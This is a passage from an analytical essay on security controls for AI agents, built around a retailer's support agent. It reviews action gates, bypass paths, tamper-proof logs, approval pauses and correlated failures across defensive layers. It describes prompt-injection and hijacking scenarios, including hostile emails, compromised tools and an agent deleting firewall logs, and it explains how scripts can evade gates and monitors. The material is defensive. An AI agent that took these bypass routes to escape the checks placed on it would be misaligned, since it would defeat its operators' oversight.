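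The retailer's support agent, as designed, exceeds this limit because it opens customer accounts, which are sensitive, and pays out money. A version that answers general questions from the published returns policy would probably be within the limit. A version that drafts replies about a customer's own order is harder to classify, because staff check each draft but the agent still reads personal data. The guidance sets no threshold for "low-risk", so two retailers could apply it honestly and reach different answers.

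One of the agencies' invented scenarios involves an agent similar to the support agent. An organisation uses it to sort support tickets and look up account details, and connects a scheduling component from another company without checking what that component can access. The system checks permissions at start-up and keeps relying on the result. An attacker takes over the component, uses account functions that should have required a new permission check for every request, and moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies blame the permissions and the weak separation between agents. They don't rule out building such a support agent, even though it handles sensitive data.

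The rest of the text has the same tension. The agencies advise requiring both agreement among several agents and a person's approval for high-stakes actions, which is advice that an organisation doing only low-risk tasks would have little use for. They also observe that agents already operate in critical infrastructure and defence. The most likely explanation is that the agencies expect many readers to go beyond low-risk tasks and want them to use better controls when they do, but the text doesn't say so.

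### A menu without prescription: the Australian report

Reid and colleagues describe ways in which multi-agent systems can fail and list controls that could address each failure. They leave the deploying organisation to choose among them by weighing its exposure, the cost and the fit with its use, because the same failure can justify very different controls in two deployments. A company may accept a fairly high failure rate when the harm is minor but need several strong controls when the harm is severe.

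The frameworks sort controls by the job each one does. In the gift-card refund example, a rule that rejects ineligible orders is a prevention control because it acts before the failure. Reversing a refund and revoking the agent's key are recovery controls. Sending the agent test attacks to check whether the rule holds is an assurance activity. The agent's identity and its logs are foundational controls because the others depend on them. A retailer that sorted its own controls this way might find that it had several prevention controls but no way to recover from a failure.

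Reid and colleagues' report also has tiers, but they are based on who governs the agents, not how much harm the agents could do. Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent in the system. Under federated governance, several organisations accept shared rules. In open environments, agents interact with unknown counterparties and no central authority governs them. An organisation is less able to apply controls itself at each successive tier, so the report identifies who can apply each one.

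The support agent could fall under all three. If the retailer splits it into an email reader, an account agent and a reply writer, they are under singular governance, and the retailer can set permissions and keep logs for all of them. If the account agent asks a delivery company's agent where a parcel is, the two companies need shared rules about identity and what each agent may request. If a customer's personal AI assistant writes to complain about a lamp, the support agent is dealing with an agent nobody has vouched for. Reid and colleagues say that an organisation enters an open environment through its own deployment decisions, and also report that consumers' agents are starting to use companies' customer services, so a retailer with a public email address may have entered an open environment without realising it.

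A menu of controls avoids false precision and doesn't impose unnecessary controls on harmless agents, but it gives little help to the organisations that need help most. A retailer with no security staff can't easily tell whether "stronger and more numerous controls" means two more or ten. The report focuses on failures between agents and refers readers to other sources, including the Five Eyes agencies, for guidance on single agents.

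### Recording and testing the choice: Agent Reliability Profiles

An organisation that chooses its own controls still has to persuade others that they work. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose a standard document for doing this. They wrote the working draft for banks and insurers but think the approach could work elsewhere. The draft comes largely from MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks.

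Each profile contains one claim that tests can disprove, which is that the agent works reliably at a stated level of autonomy, in a stated setting, for stated kinds of action, and under stated controls. Autonomy runs from T0, where the agent can only read or suggest, to T4, where it acts without approval and software blocks anything outside its limits. Actions fall into twelve classes, ordered roughly by how hard they are to reverse, from reading data to creating other agents. The draft also lists 55 controls for the institution to choose from, and the profile records which ones are present and whether anyone has tested them.

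For the support agent, the retailer might claim T3, meaning the agent handles whole tasks and asks for help when it is unsure or something triggers a handover. The permitted actions would include reading accounts, writing to customers and paying refunds, and the prohibited actions would include changing anyone's access rights. A tester could then check the agent's credential. If it allowed changes to access rights, that part of the claim would be false, even if the agent had never changed any.

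Even with a standard vocabulary, the retailer would have to make debatable choices. For example, Hsu and colleagues class "bounded" transactions as partially reversible and moving funds as irreversible, and a refund could count as either.

Hsu and colleagues treat human approval more strictly than the AWS matrix does. AWS places an agent in Scope 2 if a person must confirm every change. Hsu and colleagues would also look at how people use the approval step. For an agent to qualify for T2, the tier in which a person approves every material action, its logs should show that reviewers take time over proposals and sometimes edit or reject them. Testers can also insert harmless but wrong proposals and count how many the reviewers catch. If staff at the shop approve every refund within two seconds, the agent is operating at T3, even if its settings require approval.

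This also suggests that less autonomy does not always mean less risk. Hsu and colleagues argue that a T4 agent with a well-tested way to stop safely may be safer than a T3 agent whose human backup has stopped paying attention. In such a case, a framework that simply assigns fewer controls to lower tiers would give the riskier agent fewer controls than the safer one.

The evidence behind a profile has three levels. At Level 1, the institution compiles its own documents and settings and runs no tests. At Level 2, it tests the agent in its own environment, and at Level 3, an independent assessor does the testing. The profile's overall level is the lowest level reached by any of its four parts, so thorough testing of the controls can't make up for an untested claim about autonomy. The draft also sets minimum results, called floors. An agent that fails one gets no profile, even if its average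 performance is excellent. A new model, an added tool or a weakened control can void the profile.

Hsu and colleagues point out that an organisation can follow NIST's framework for managing AI risk without measuring whether a particular agent is reliable. They also explain that a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, shows that an organisation has a well-structured management system but not how any one agent behaves. AWS maps its six dimensions to parts of that standard. The mapping may save work before an audit, but it can't show that the support agent would refuse the gift-card refund.

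### How much autonomy controls can justify

AWS and the Five Eyes agencies both recommend least privilege, several layers of defence, careful logging, human approval for serious actions and a gradual increase in autonomy. They disagree about how far to increase autonomy. AWS considers full agency appropriate for organisations with mature controls, monitoring and assurance, while the agencies would limit every organisation to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature.

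AWS argues in its security principles that the benefits of agents "clearly outweigh the risks in many domains", and it treats rapid adoption as confirmation. Adoption is weak support because it shows that buyers expect to benefit, and many of them may not know the risks or may not be harmed by a failure themselves. A failure can also harm people who had no part in the decision, such as customers whose records leak.

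AWS's technical argument is better. It relies on deterministic controls outside the model, and much of this is established technology. For example, AWS isolates agents in small virtual machines and says its staff have mathematically verified key parts of the software that runs them. AWS would also have a person decide on financial transactions at first, while the organisation records what the agent recommended, what the person decided and what happened. Once the agent and the person have agreed on one kind of operation for a long time, the organisation can switch to checking those operations afterwards, and eventually give the agent full autonomy over them.

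AWS also points out that if people must approve everything, they start approving without thinking, and the organisation ends up blaming staff for mistakes that its own process made likely.

The agencies base their case on how little anyone can verify. They describe the standards as immature and the security tools for agents as incomplete. Small changes in wording can change the results of existing evaluations, which capture only part of real use. Models may also behave differently during evaluation. The agencies conclude that these gaps make reliable validation "nearly impossible". They add that failures often come from interactions among models, tools and people, so testing each component separately may miss them. If an organisation can't tell whether its controls are mature, it can't use AWS's condition for full agency as a limit.

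The two positions lead to similar behaviour on the support agent's first day, because AWS would also have a person approve the refunds, but they diverge after a few months of good results. Suppose staff review 1,000 refund recommendations and find no errors. The true error rate for ordinary emails like those is probably below about 0.3%, and AWS would treat that record as grounds for loosening the approval requirement. The agencies have the stronger argument here, because the thousand emails may have included none written to deceive the agent, so the record is very weak evidence of how it would handle one.

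AWS's argument is stronger where fixed rules limit the worst outcome. If software outside the model allows at most 40 refunds a day of no more than 30 pounds each, a completely hijacked agent can pay out at most 1,200 pounds a day. The retailer can decide whether it can bear that loss without knowing how often the model would fall for an attack, as long as it knows that every refund passes through the limit. A leak is harder to contain this way because even one record may do serious harm, but a credential that opens only the sender's account would remove most of that danger. The agencies' ceiling makes the most sense for agents whose worst outcome such rules can't limit, like the retailer's coding agent, which can change the live shop.

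Each side also has an incentive to lean the way it does. AWS sells the controls it recommends. Its posts name its own products for isolating agents, checking tool calls and filtering text, and its account of what to add in Scope 3 names two of them. AWS also rents out computing power, so more autonomous agents would bring it more business. Security agencies are likely to face more criticism for a breach they failed to warn about than for savings that organisations never made. These incentives don't make either argument wrong. Many of the controls AWS recommends are standard practice, and the agencies recommend most of them too.

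### The evidence behind the mappings

Researchers would need to compare outcomes to validate a mapping from risk levels to controls. For example, they could give some Scope 3 agents the controls on AWS's list and others a shorter list, then measure how many attacks succeed or how much the incidents cost. AWS, the Five Eyes agencies, and Reid and colleagues report no such test. NIST has no agent overlay to test. Hsu and colleagues offer a method for testing individual agents, but no results that connect a tier to the controls it needs.

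The frameworks draw on other kinds of evidence. AWS cites its work with customers and its experience of running agents, but publishes no failure rates by scope. The Five Eyes agencies use invented scenarios to illustrate the risks they describe. Reid and colleagues reviewed research and consulted people at marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and they acknowledge gaps in the evidence about how systems of agents fail. Such experience can show that a control is practical and addresses a real problem, but not that a Scope 2 agent is safe without the controls that AWS introduces in Scope 3.

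AWS notes that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, and the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, have referred to its matrix. One of the two people who wrote the launch post sits on the coalition's governing board and on a review board for OWASP's work on agents. Such overlap is normal in a small field, but it makes the references less independent than they look.

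A maturity model defines a series of levels, each with more practices in place than the one below. Organisations often turn their level into a score, which can look like the missing measurement. *Governing Bring Your Own AI* (Bello and Hastings, 2026) presents a maturity model for a related problem, employees' use of personal accounts with tools such as ChatGPT for work. Its five levels run from a simple ban to a full set of technical controls with continuous monitoring. A company's governance score rises from 1.3 to 4.3 out of 5 as it moves up the levels.

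The formula explains why:

Score = 1 + 4 × (0.4R + 0.3C + 0.3T)

T is the share of seven families of technical control that the company has switched on, such as tools that inspect outgoing files or block certain websites. C is the share of the coverage in existing AI frameworks that the company can still enforce when employees use their own accounts. The model calculates C from T, assuming that a full set of controls closes 90% of the gap. R is the reduction in risk, which the model also calculates from the controls in use, using effects that were either taken from earlier studies or assumed. Nobody measured any of the three in a company that had climbed the ladder.

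If the controls prevented no harm, R would stay at zero. With all seven families switched on, T would still be 1 and C about 0.92, so the score would reach about 3.3 and roughly two-thirds of the improvement would remain.

Bello and Hastings acknowledge that coverage rises "by construction", describe the model as directional, and leave empirical tests to future work. They also varied the weights and one important assumption, and the score went up at every level each time. They explain that the structure of the model guarantees this. The formula adds points for controls, so the consistent increase is not evidence that the result is robust.

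Their own cases include a failure that the score would not reflect. In 2023, a US court sanctioned a lawyer who had filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Nothing confidential had left the firm, so tools that monitor outgoing data would not have caught the problem. A firm could have all seven families of control, with 100% coverage, and still file the same brief.

The retailer could easily build a similar score from the AWS matrix by awarding a point for each control it has in each of the six dimensions. A simple list of permitted tools would earn the same point for restricting tools as permissions tied to the user's task. But in tests by Aljumaily and colleagues, the list let through most of the working attacks, while the task-bound permissions stopped nearly all of them.

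## Which controls work only when others are present

A score that awards a point for each control also fails to show which controls work alone and which depend on something else. The rule against refunding gift cards blocks the stranger's refund with or without an input filter, and the filter can catch the email with or without the rule. Either control can stop this attack, so the two are redundant against it. An alert about unusual refunds, however, depends on someone reading it, and making the alert more accurate doesn't help if no one checks the inbox.

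A retailer that can afford only half the controls in a stack needs to choose them carefully. If it drops one of two redundant controls, it loses a backup. The value of that backup depends on how often the same attack would have defeated both controls. If it drops a control that three others depend on, it may also lose the benefit of those three, even though it still pays for them.

Two controls can be related in both ways, depending on the attack. Suppose an injected instruction tells the support agent to post an account record to an outside server. If the agent uses its web tool, the action gate and egress control could each block the request. If the agent runs a script that opens its own connection, the request never reaches the gate, and only egress control can stop it. A team should therefore take one attack at a time, remove one control on paper and work out what the other would still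 stop.

### An action gate needs every action to pass through it

A gate can check only the calls it receives. Suppose the retailer routes its refund tool through the gate and later gives the agent a scripting tool for calculating partial refunds. An injected instruction gets the agent to write a script that requests a gift-card refund directly from the payment company. The gate receives only a request to run the script, which its rules allow, so the refund request reaches the payment company unchecked. This is a bypass path, a route by which an action takes effect without passing through a given control.

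The gate lacks complete mediation, a security principle that Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975. It requires every access to a protected resource to pass through the check. A gate is a reference monitor if it has this property, attackers can't tamper with it, and engineers can verify how it behaves. *Causality Laundering* (2026) claims all three properties for a gate between a model and its MCP tools, but the claim of complete mediation holds only if the gate is the only connection between them. If a developer connected the agent directly to a second tool server, the gate would still work as designed, but some of the agent's actions would bypass it.

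Isolation removes the other connections. *Kairos* (2026) notes that a monitor at the point where an agent calls its tools receives only the actions the agent declares, so it places its monitor on the boundary of an isolated environment that has no other way out. *AgentBouncer* (2026) checks at a lower level, by intercepting the system calls a tool makes as it runs. These are requests to the operating system, such as to open a file or a connection. AgentBouncer can refuse a harmful request before it takes effect and let the rest of the tool's work continue, so the script could finish its arithmetic without reaching the payment company. It combines a preset policy with a language model that judges whether a request is necessary and safe, so it covers more actions than an ordinary gate but still relies partly on a model's judgement.

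Egress control could block the script's route by letting only the gate contact the payment company. The payment company could also refuse the script's request. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes a design in which the systems that carry out changes reject any credential that doesn't come from the gate. Rejecting such credentials may be the most useful of these measures for the support agent because it also blocks routes that nobody thought of, but it fails if an old key with refund rights still works somewhere.

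Agents still need isolation even when their tool calls are checked more strictly. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a system in which an agent must attach to each tool call a mathematical proof that the call respects an agreed contract. A small program checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is correct. In the paper's example, an agent arranging a family's trip may commit at most 2,000 euros and may send a passport only to the consulate. If a malicious message supplies another address, the call fails because the agent can't prove that sending the passport there respects the contract.

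The proof that the limits hold for any agent, even a malicious one, assumes that the agent runs in a sandbox whose only outside channel is the contract's tools, and that the tools' descriptions are accurate. An agent with its own outside connection and a copy of the passport could send the passport anywhere without proving anything.

### What a bypass path costs

A simple formula gives the share of harmful actions that take effect despite the gate:

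Overall miss rate = u + (1 − u)m

Here, u is the share of harmful actions that avoid the gate, and m is the gate's miss rate, the share of harmful actions reaching it that it allows. All the actions in u succeed because nothing checks them. Of the remaining share, 1 − u, the gate allows a fraction m. The table applies the formula to 1,000 harmful actions, using invented rates.

| Case | Avoid the gate | Reach the gate but get through | Overall miss rate |
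|---|---|---|---|
| u = 0.30, m = 0.02 | 300 | 14 | 31.4% |
| Gate misses half as many: u = 0.30, m = 0.01 | 300 | 7 | 30.7% |
| Most bypass paths closed: u = 0.03, m = 0.02 | 30 | About 19 | 4.9% |

Halving the gate's miss rate, m, stops 7 more harmful actions, while closing most of the bypass paths stops about 265 more. Even a perfect gate can't lower the overall rate below u, the share of harmful actions that bypass it. Closing every bypass path would lower the overall rate by u(1 − m), and a perfect gate would lower it by (1 − u)m. Closing the paths therefore helps more whenever u is larger than m, so a team should try to estimate u before it pays for a more accurate gate.

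The formula assumes that no other control stops the actions that avoid the gate. If egress control stops a share c of them, the first term falls to u(1 − c). The formula also treats u as fixed, which is optimistic because an adaptive attacker who finds an open route can use it every time, bringing u close to 1.

Teams will rarely know u precisely. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes a gate built into an operating system, reports that the gate covered 43 of the 59 routes from the agent to the system. The paper withdraws an earlier claim of complete coverage of 123 paths and discloses six system-call paths left ungated until a later release.

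The other 16 routes are 27% of the total, but u isn't necessarily 0.27, because harmful actions aren't spread evenly across routes. One unguarded route that can pay refunds matters more than 15 that can only read the time. Listing the routes is still a sensible start, because a team can't estimate how often attackers would use a route it doesn't know about.

### Monitoring and per-user permissions need separate identities

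Many systems record which account performed an action, but several people or programs may share that account. If the support agent logs in to the refund system with the customer service team's shared account, and that account pays 30 gift-card refunds overnight, a monitoring system can count the refunds but can't show whether the agent, an employee or a thief with the password made them. Shutting down the account would stop the refunds but also lock out the staff.

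The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its Five Eyes partners recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic keys, keeping a register of approved agents and refusing any agent or key that isn't on it. One of their hypothetical scenarios shows why a separate identity may not be enough. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent, then uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every action, and staff are slow to notice.

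The logs therefore also need to show what led to each action. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a specification for action gates, requires each record to identify the person the agent was acting for, the service account, the agent and session, and the agent's privileges at the time. If the gate can't verify an identity, it must block the action or flag it. With such records, the retailer could trace a false refund to one email and search for other refunds prompted by the same sender.

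Gaps in the logs let actions bypass monitoring. The Five Eyes agencies warn that tools may act outside the area an organisation monitors. If the retailer's logs cover only refunds that pass through the gate, a monitor that reads those logs will never flag a refund made by the script, even an unusual one. A copy of the payment company's records would fill that gap.

Per-user permissions work only if the customer's identity is reliably verified, as well as the agent's. Anyone can forge the name on an email. If the retailer issues a single-account credential based on that name, a stranger can impersonate a customer and get into their account. Requiring a log-in or a code sent to the address on file would be safer.

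### Logs and backups need storage the agent can't alter

In another Five Eyes scenario, an organisation gives an agent broad permission to change files so it can install security updates. A malicious insider asks it to apply an update and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both. The firewall had recorded the evidence correctly, but the agent could delete it. The agencies recommend isolating agents so they can't write to logs, and requiring a person to approve any request to delete logs. AWS compares this to the ordinary rule that employees can't edit their own audit logs.

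Errico also recommends that each entry in an agent's session log include a hash, which is a short code calculated from the previous entry. If someone changes an old entry, its hash no longer matches the stored one. An attacker who can rewrite the whole log could recalculate all the hashes, so the separate record of each action also needs a digital signature, made with a key that the agent doesn't have. These measures reveal tampering but can't bring back what the agent deleted, so the logs still need separate storage.

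Backups have the same weakness. A nightly copy of the customer database makes the coding agent's mistakes reversible only if the agent's credential can't delete the copies. Otherwise, a single bad clean-up command could remove the database and every backup. The retailer should keep the copies under an account the agent can't use. It should also keep several past versions, because if no one notices damage for a day, the next backup would otherwise overwrite the last good copy with damaged data.

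### Alerts and approvals need someone who can stop the action

An employee who receives an alert at 2 a.m. can do little if only another team can revoke the agent's key and that team starts work at 9 a.m. Until then, the alert improves the record of the attack but doesn't limit the damage. The retailer could let the employee suspend the key, or have software suspend it after five blocked refunds in an hour. The Five Eyes agencies recommend such automatic restrictions when an agent behaves unexpectedly, and note that agents can act faster than people can monitor them.

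Approval needs a reviewer who is available, has time and can see the relevant records. AARM requires the gate to hold an action until someone decides, and Errico recommends refusing it if nobody answers in time. With that timeout, if the retailer has no reviewers at weekends, every weekend refund that needs approval will fail. This is safe, but customers will complain, and someone may be tempted to switch approval off.

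The reviewer's refusal also has to stop the action. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six open-source agent frameworks, which connect models to tools and run their actions. Five can pause for approval before an action, but in all five, another action proposed at the same time could run during the pause. The support agent might propose a letter admitting fault, which needs approval, together with the refund the letter promises. The payment company may have paid the refund by the time the reviewer rejects the letter.

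In 1,200 test runs with live models, an action took effect during the pause 215 times. On more natural benchmark tasks, the models made changes one at a time and the fault did not appear, but injected instructions could reliably trigger it. Khan also found cases in which an action took effect after the software had reported that the run was cancelled or had timed out. A retailer that relies on a "stop" button should therefore test whether a refund already in progress still goes through.

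Khan repaired these faults with a gate outside the framework that holds every action until a decision arrives. It blocked every violation found in the tests and added about a millisecond to each change, but it works only if every action passes through it. The operating system can enforce this for network traffic, but a malicious tool could still act through shared files or memory unless other restrictions prevent it. An approval step has the same weakness as an automatic gate if actions can bypass it.

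*Kairos* points out that the agent must also learn that someone refused the action. Otherwise it may continue as if the action had happened and tell the customer that the refund is on its way.

### Four layers for healthcare agents

*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes a design that combines several of these dependencies for nine OpenClaw agents at a healthcare technology company, where a leak of patient data could break US law. A sandbox separates each agent's commands from the host computer. A credential proxy running beside the agent holds the keys to outside services. The agent sends its requests to the proxy, which adds the right key and forwards them, so the agent never has the key. Each type of agent also has its own egress list.

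The fourth layer, prompt integrity, labels outside text as untrusted and attaches reliable information about who sent each message. It also gives the model five rules, including one against treating quoted text as a command. Maiti calls this layer the most brittle of the four because it works only if the model follows instructions. If this layer fails, a hijacked agent still has no raw keys to steal, can't contact unlisted servers and can't easily damage the host.

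The other three layers also depend on other controls. The proxy protects the keys only if the sandbox keeps the agent away from the proxy's files and no copies of the keys exist elsewhere. An audit of the company's agents found 12 keys in one agent's start-up file. A hijacked agent can still send harmful requests through the proxy, so the proxy limits their size, rate and destination. The egress list for development agents includes GitHub, where anyone can open an account, so the list alone might not stop an agent from sending stolen text to an attacker's project there.

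Maiti compares the design with 11 cases from a two-week red-teaming study of OpenClaw agents and claims direct protection in nine. One of the nine appears to be a case of agents helping each other, which needed no defence, so eight is a fairer count. Maiti lists only the prompt integrity layer against three of the attacks: a stranger posing as an agent's owner, instructions planted in an outside document, and emotional pressure on an agent to make harmful concessions. The other layers might limit the damage, but the design has little redundancy against attacks that persuade an agent to misuse its legitimate access. The comparison is also theoretical, with no measured attack rates for the full stack.

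Maiti describes the architecture as deployed, but a comparison of its stages lists the full four-layer version as a migration target. By March 2026, the company had given all nine agents the five rules but had not yet moved the agents to the infrastructure with the new sandboxes, credential proxies and individual egress lists. The rules, which are the most brittle layer, were therefore operating without most of the protection meant to contain their failures. By default, OpenClaw agents can also edit the instruction file that contains the rules, so that file needs protection.

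The company also uses an AI agent to audit the others. It found four serious faults, including the exposed keys, and the company fixed them the same day. Because the auditor can log in to all nine machines, an attacker would gain more by hijacking it than by hijacking any other agent. The company records the auditor's actions in logs that the auditor can't change or delete, which preserves evidence of a hijacking but doesn't prevent one. Maiti suggests that future designs could separate the power to scan machines from the power to change them.

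### Warnings that later layers can use

Some layers work alone but work better with information from others. *AGENTWARD* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) places a layer at each of five stages: start-up, input, memory, decision and execution. A later layer can block something that an earlier one allowed. The layers also share a record of anything suspicious found during the session, so warnings from one stage carry forward to later ones.

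In one of the two case studies, a user installs an add-on that contains hidden instructions to steal data. The start-up layer detects a mismatch between the add-on's contents and its description, but the confidence level is too low to block it, so the layer records a warning. Later, during an ordinary programming task, the agent tries to read a sensitive file and prepare it for sending. The decision layer checks this plan against the user's request and the earlier warning, and flags it as going beyond the task. The execution layer then tightens the agent's permissions and blocks the attempt.

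The retailer could use the same idea. When its filter gives an email a borderline score, the agent could answer as usual while the gate sends any refund in that session to a person for review. This would let the retailer act on the warning without blocking an honest customer. False alarms would give staff some extra reviews, but most customers who only wanted to know where their parcel was would notice nothing.

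If the shared record fails, each layer can still act on its own evidence, so the loss is smaller than when an attacker bypasses a gate. But an agent that could edit the record might erase the warnings. Zhang and colleagues built their prototype as an OpenClaw plug-in, so its record may need protection from an agent that can run commands on the same machine. The prototype looks for dangerous patterns in tool calls, while the full design includes monitoring by the operating system. Zhang and colleagues use two case studies to show how warnings can help later layers, but they don't measure how many attacks this stops.

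### Where to put the gate

A gate's position determines which actions reach it and how much it can learn about them. Errico compares four positions.

| Position | What the organisation must control | What the gate may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway between the agent and its tools | The network | Direct web requests, database connections, local files and shell commands |
| Code inside the agent | The agent's code | Tools that developers add later or connect without the check |
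| Operating system | The host computer | The meaning of an action, such as whether a connection carries a gift-card refund |
| Hook supplied by the agent's vendor | Only the rules | Any action or information the vendor leaves out |

Code inside the agent has the most information, including the customer's original request, but a programming mistake can easily create a way around it. The operating system is much harder to bypass but has too little information to apply the gift-card rule. Errico therefore treats operating-system monitoring as a backstop that can't meet the AARM specification alone. A retailer that runs its own agent could put detailed refund rules in a gateway and use the operating system to block connections that bypass the gateway. The comparison seems reasonable but rests on analysis, and Errico reports no attacks on the four positions.

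A retailer that buys a finished support agent running on the vendor's computers can't use the first three positions. It needs the vendor to provide a hook, a connection that sends each proposed action to the retailer's policy service. The vendor's system has to wait for an answer before it acts, and the retailer should be able to set it to refuse the action if no answer comes. A hook that reports actions after they start only provides monitoring. The retailer also has to trust that none of the agent's tools bypass the hook.

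Without a hook, the retailer can still put the gift-card rule and the refund limits inside its own refund system, and give the agent credentials that open one customer account at a time. Errico describes such coverage as partial, because it applies only to tools the retailer provides. It can't stop a reply that leaves through the vendor's mail server or protect customer records that the vendor has already copied. The retailer can ask for hooks and logs in the contract to cover these cases, but the contract itself can't block an email.

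The retailer may be in a stronger position on refunds than this suggests. If every refund has to go through the refund system, an agent can't bypass a rule inside that system, wherever the agent runs. A retailer with little access to its agent should probably start with such a rule.

### Ordinary security comes first

Many of these requirements have little to do with AI. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners list prerequisites that include strong authentication, sandboxed infrastructure, access limited to the resources and times needed, and credentials that expire when a job ends. Without these, the retailer might put careful controls around an agent whose permanent credential still gives access to the whole customer database from any computer.

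Other items on the list support approvals and alerts. The system should check that messages between components are recent and unaltered. Otherwise, an attacker could copy the message approving one refund and resend it to approve another. Organisations should also use only components they fully understand, which makes it easier to find ways around the controls. They should regularly test their incident response plans too, since a test might show that the employee on night duty can't suspend the agent's key.

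The list doesn't explain which agent controls depend on which measures, and it leaves out important ones such as egress control, backups and log protection, although the main guidance covers log protection. A retailer that treated the list as complete could still have a gate that can be bypassed and logs that its agent can erase. AWS also recommends using AI-specific controls in addition to ordinary security measures, never in place of them.

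The table sets out what each control requires and what protection remains without it.

| Control | What it requires | What is left if the requirement is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Access to everything the agent reads | Some protection for the sources it covers |
| Instructions and text marking | A model that follows them; a file the agent can't edit | Unreliable protection that an attacker may be able to remove |
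| Rule inside the refund system | No other way to pay a refund | Limits on refunds that use that system |
| Action gate | Isolation, egress control and target systems that accept only the gate's credential | Checks on submitted actions, with other routes open |
| Sandbox | Narrow credentials for outside systems | Protection for the host, but not for the accounts the agent can open |
| Credential proxy | Isolation from the agent, no stray keys and limits on requests | A tidier store of keys that a hijacked agent may steal, avoid or misuse |
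| Egress control | Enforcement outside the agent; checks on permitted channels | Little protection if the agent can change the rules; leaks through email or listed services if only the channel checks are missing |
| Per-customer permissions | A reliable check of the customer's identity | Separation between accounts that an impostor can defeat |
| Monitoring | A separate agent identity and complete logs | Signs of trouble with no clear source, and no sign of unlogged actions |
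| Logs | Storage the agent can't alter | A useful record of ordinary errors, but unreliable evidence after an attack |
| Backups | Separate storage and credentials, with several past versions | Protection against some equipment failures, but little against a destructive agent |
| Alerts | A person or automatic rule able to revoke access | Evidence for a later investigation |
| Human approval | A gate that holds the action; a reviewer with time and the original records | A recorded decision that may be uninformed or too late |
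| Shared warnings | A record the agent can't edit | Each layer's own judgement |
| Vendor's hook | Coverage of every action; a wait for the retailer's answer | Partial checks or reports of actions already under way |

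## How often several layers fail on the same attack

Suppose the retailer has closed its bypass paths, so every refund the support agent proposes goes first to a rule-based gate and then to an LLM judge. A few harmful refunds will still get past both. The joint miss rate is the share of harmful cases that every layer in a stack fails to stop.

People usually estimate the joint miss rate by multiplying the layers' miss rates. If the gate misses 10% of harmful refunds and the judge misses 10% of those, 1% get through. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives a more extreme example with ten techniques for making AI models safe. If each fails 10% of the time, independently of the others, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail together, the risk stays at 10% and nine of the ten add nothing.

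Two layers fail independently if knowing that one missed an attack doesn't change the chance that the other missed it too. For layers with separate miss rates p₁ and p₂, the exact joint miss rate is

Joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here, φ is the correlation between the two layers' misses. It is zero if they fail independently and positive if they tend to miss the same attacks. Multiplying the two miss rates gives only the first term, which leaves out the correlation. If two layers each miss 10% of attacks, a correlation of 0.4 raises the share that both miss from 1% to 4.6%.

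### Programs that failed together

Software engineers faced this problem in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and the system runs every version on the same input and uses the majority answer. The method relies on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), using 27 programs written by students at two universities. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile.

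Six of the programs never failed in a million random tests, and each of the others passed more than 99% of them. But on 1,255 tests, two or more programs failed together, which is about ten times as often as if they had failed independently. On two of those tests, eight programs failed.

The students had made some of the same mistakes without talking to each other. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically valid but can fail on a computer with limited precision. The common faults Knight and Leveson had found by then all involved programs from both universities, so a shared classroom doesn't explain the pattern.

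Knight and Leveson warned that their result covered one small program and didn't make N-version programming useless. Some supporters of the method still attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had described it inaccurately. A later review, *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), found the independence assumption untenable. It also found clear evidence that using different versions improves reliability, but no agreement on how much.

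Programs can fail together even if their programmers share no particular misconception. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, credit Eckhardt and Lee with showing in 1985 that separately developed programs fail together more often than they would by chance. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* explains that this happens because some inputs are harder than others, and a hard input is more likely to make every program fail.

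The same reasoning applies to LLM judges. Suppose a judge has a 2.5% chance of missing each of 800 easy attacks and a 40% chance of missing each of 200 hard ones. It misses about 100 of the 1,000, or 10%. A second judge has the same chances and, on any given attack, fails independently of the first. The expected number of attacks that both miss is about 33, of which 32 are hard (200 × 0.4 × 0.4). Multiplying the judges' overall miss rates would predict only 10. In general, the joint miss rate for two such judges is the square of their overall miss rate plus the variance of the miss probability across attacks. For a given overall miss rate, a wider spread of difficulty therefore means more joint misses.

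Littlewood and Miller extended the model to programs developed by different methods and found that this diversity makes simultaneous failure less likely. In the example, suppose a rule layer replaces the second judge, and the 200 attacks that are hard for the rule layer are all easy for the remaining judge. The expected number of joint misses falls to about 4, fewer than if the two layers failed independently.

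Different methods don't help if everyone works from the same mistaken instructions. Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing decided against separately written versions of the 777's software because they would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, and that communication helps engineers catch mistakes in the requirements. If the retailer's refund policy doesn't mention gift cards, the gate and the judge may both enforce the policy correctly and still let the stranger's refund through.

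To be 99% confident of a failure rate no higher than one in 10,000, testers need about 46,000 trials without a failure, according to Littlewood and colleagues. Because measurement is so slow, it remains tempting to multiply the layers' individual miss rates instead. Three layers that each miss 5% of attacks would together miss about one in 8,000 if they failed independently. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence for systems that must almost never fail.

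### One rule layer and four LLM judges

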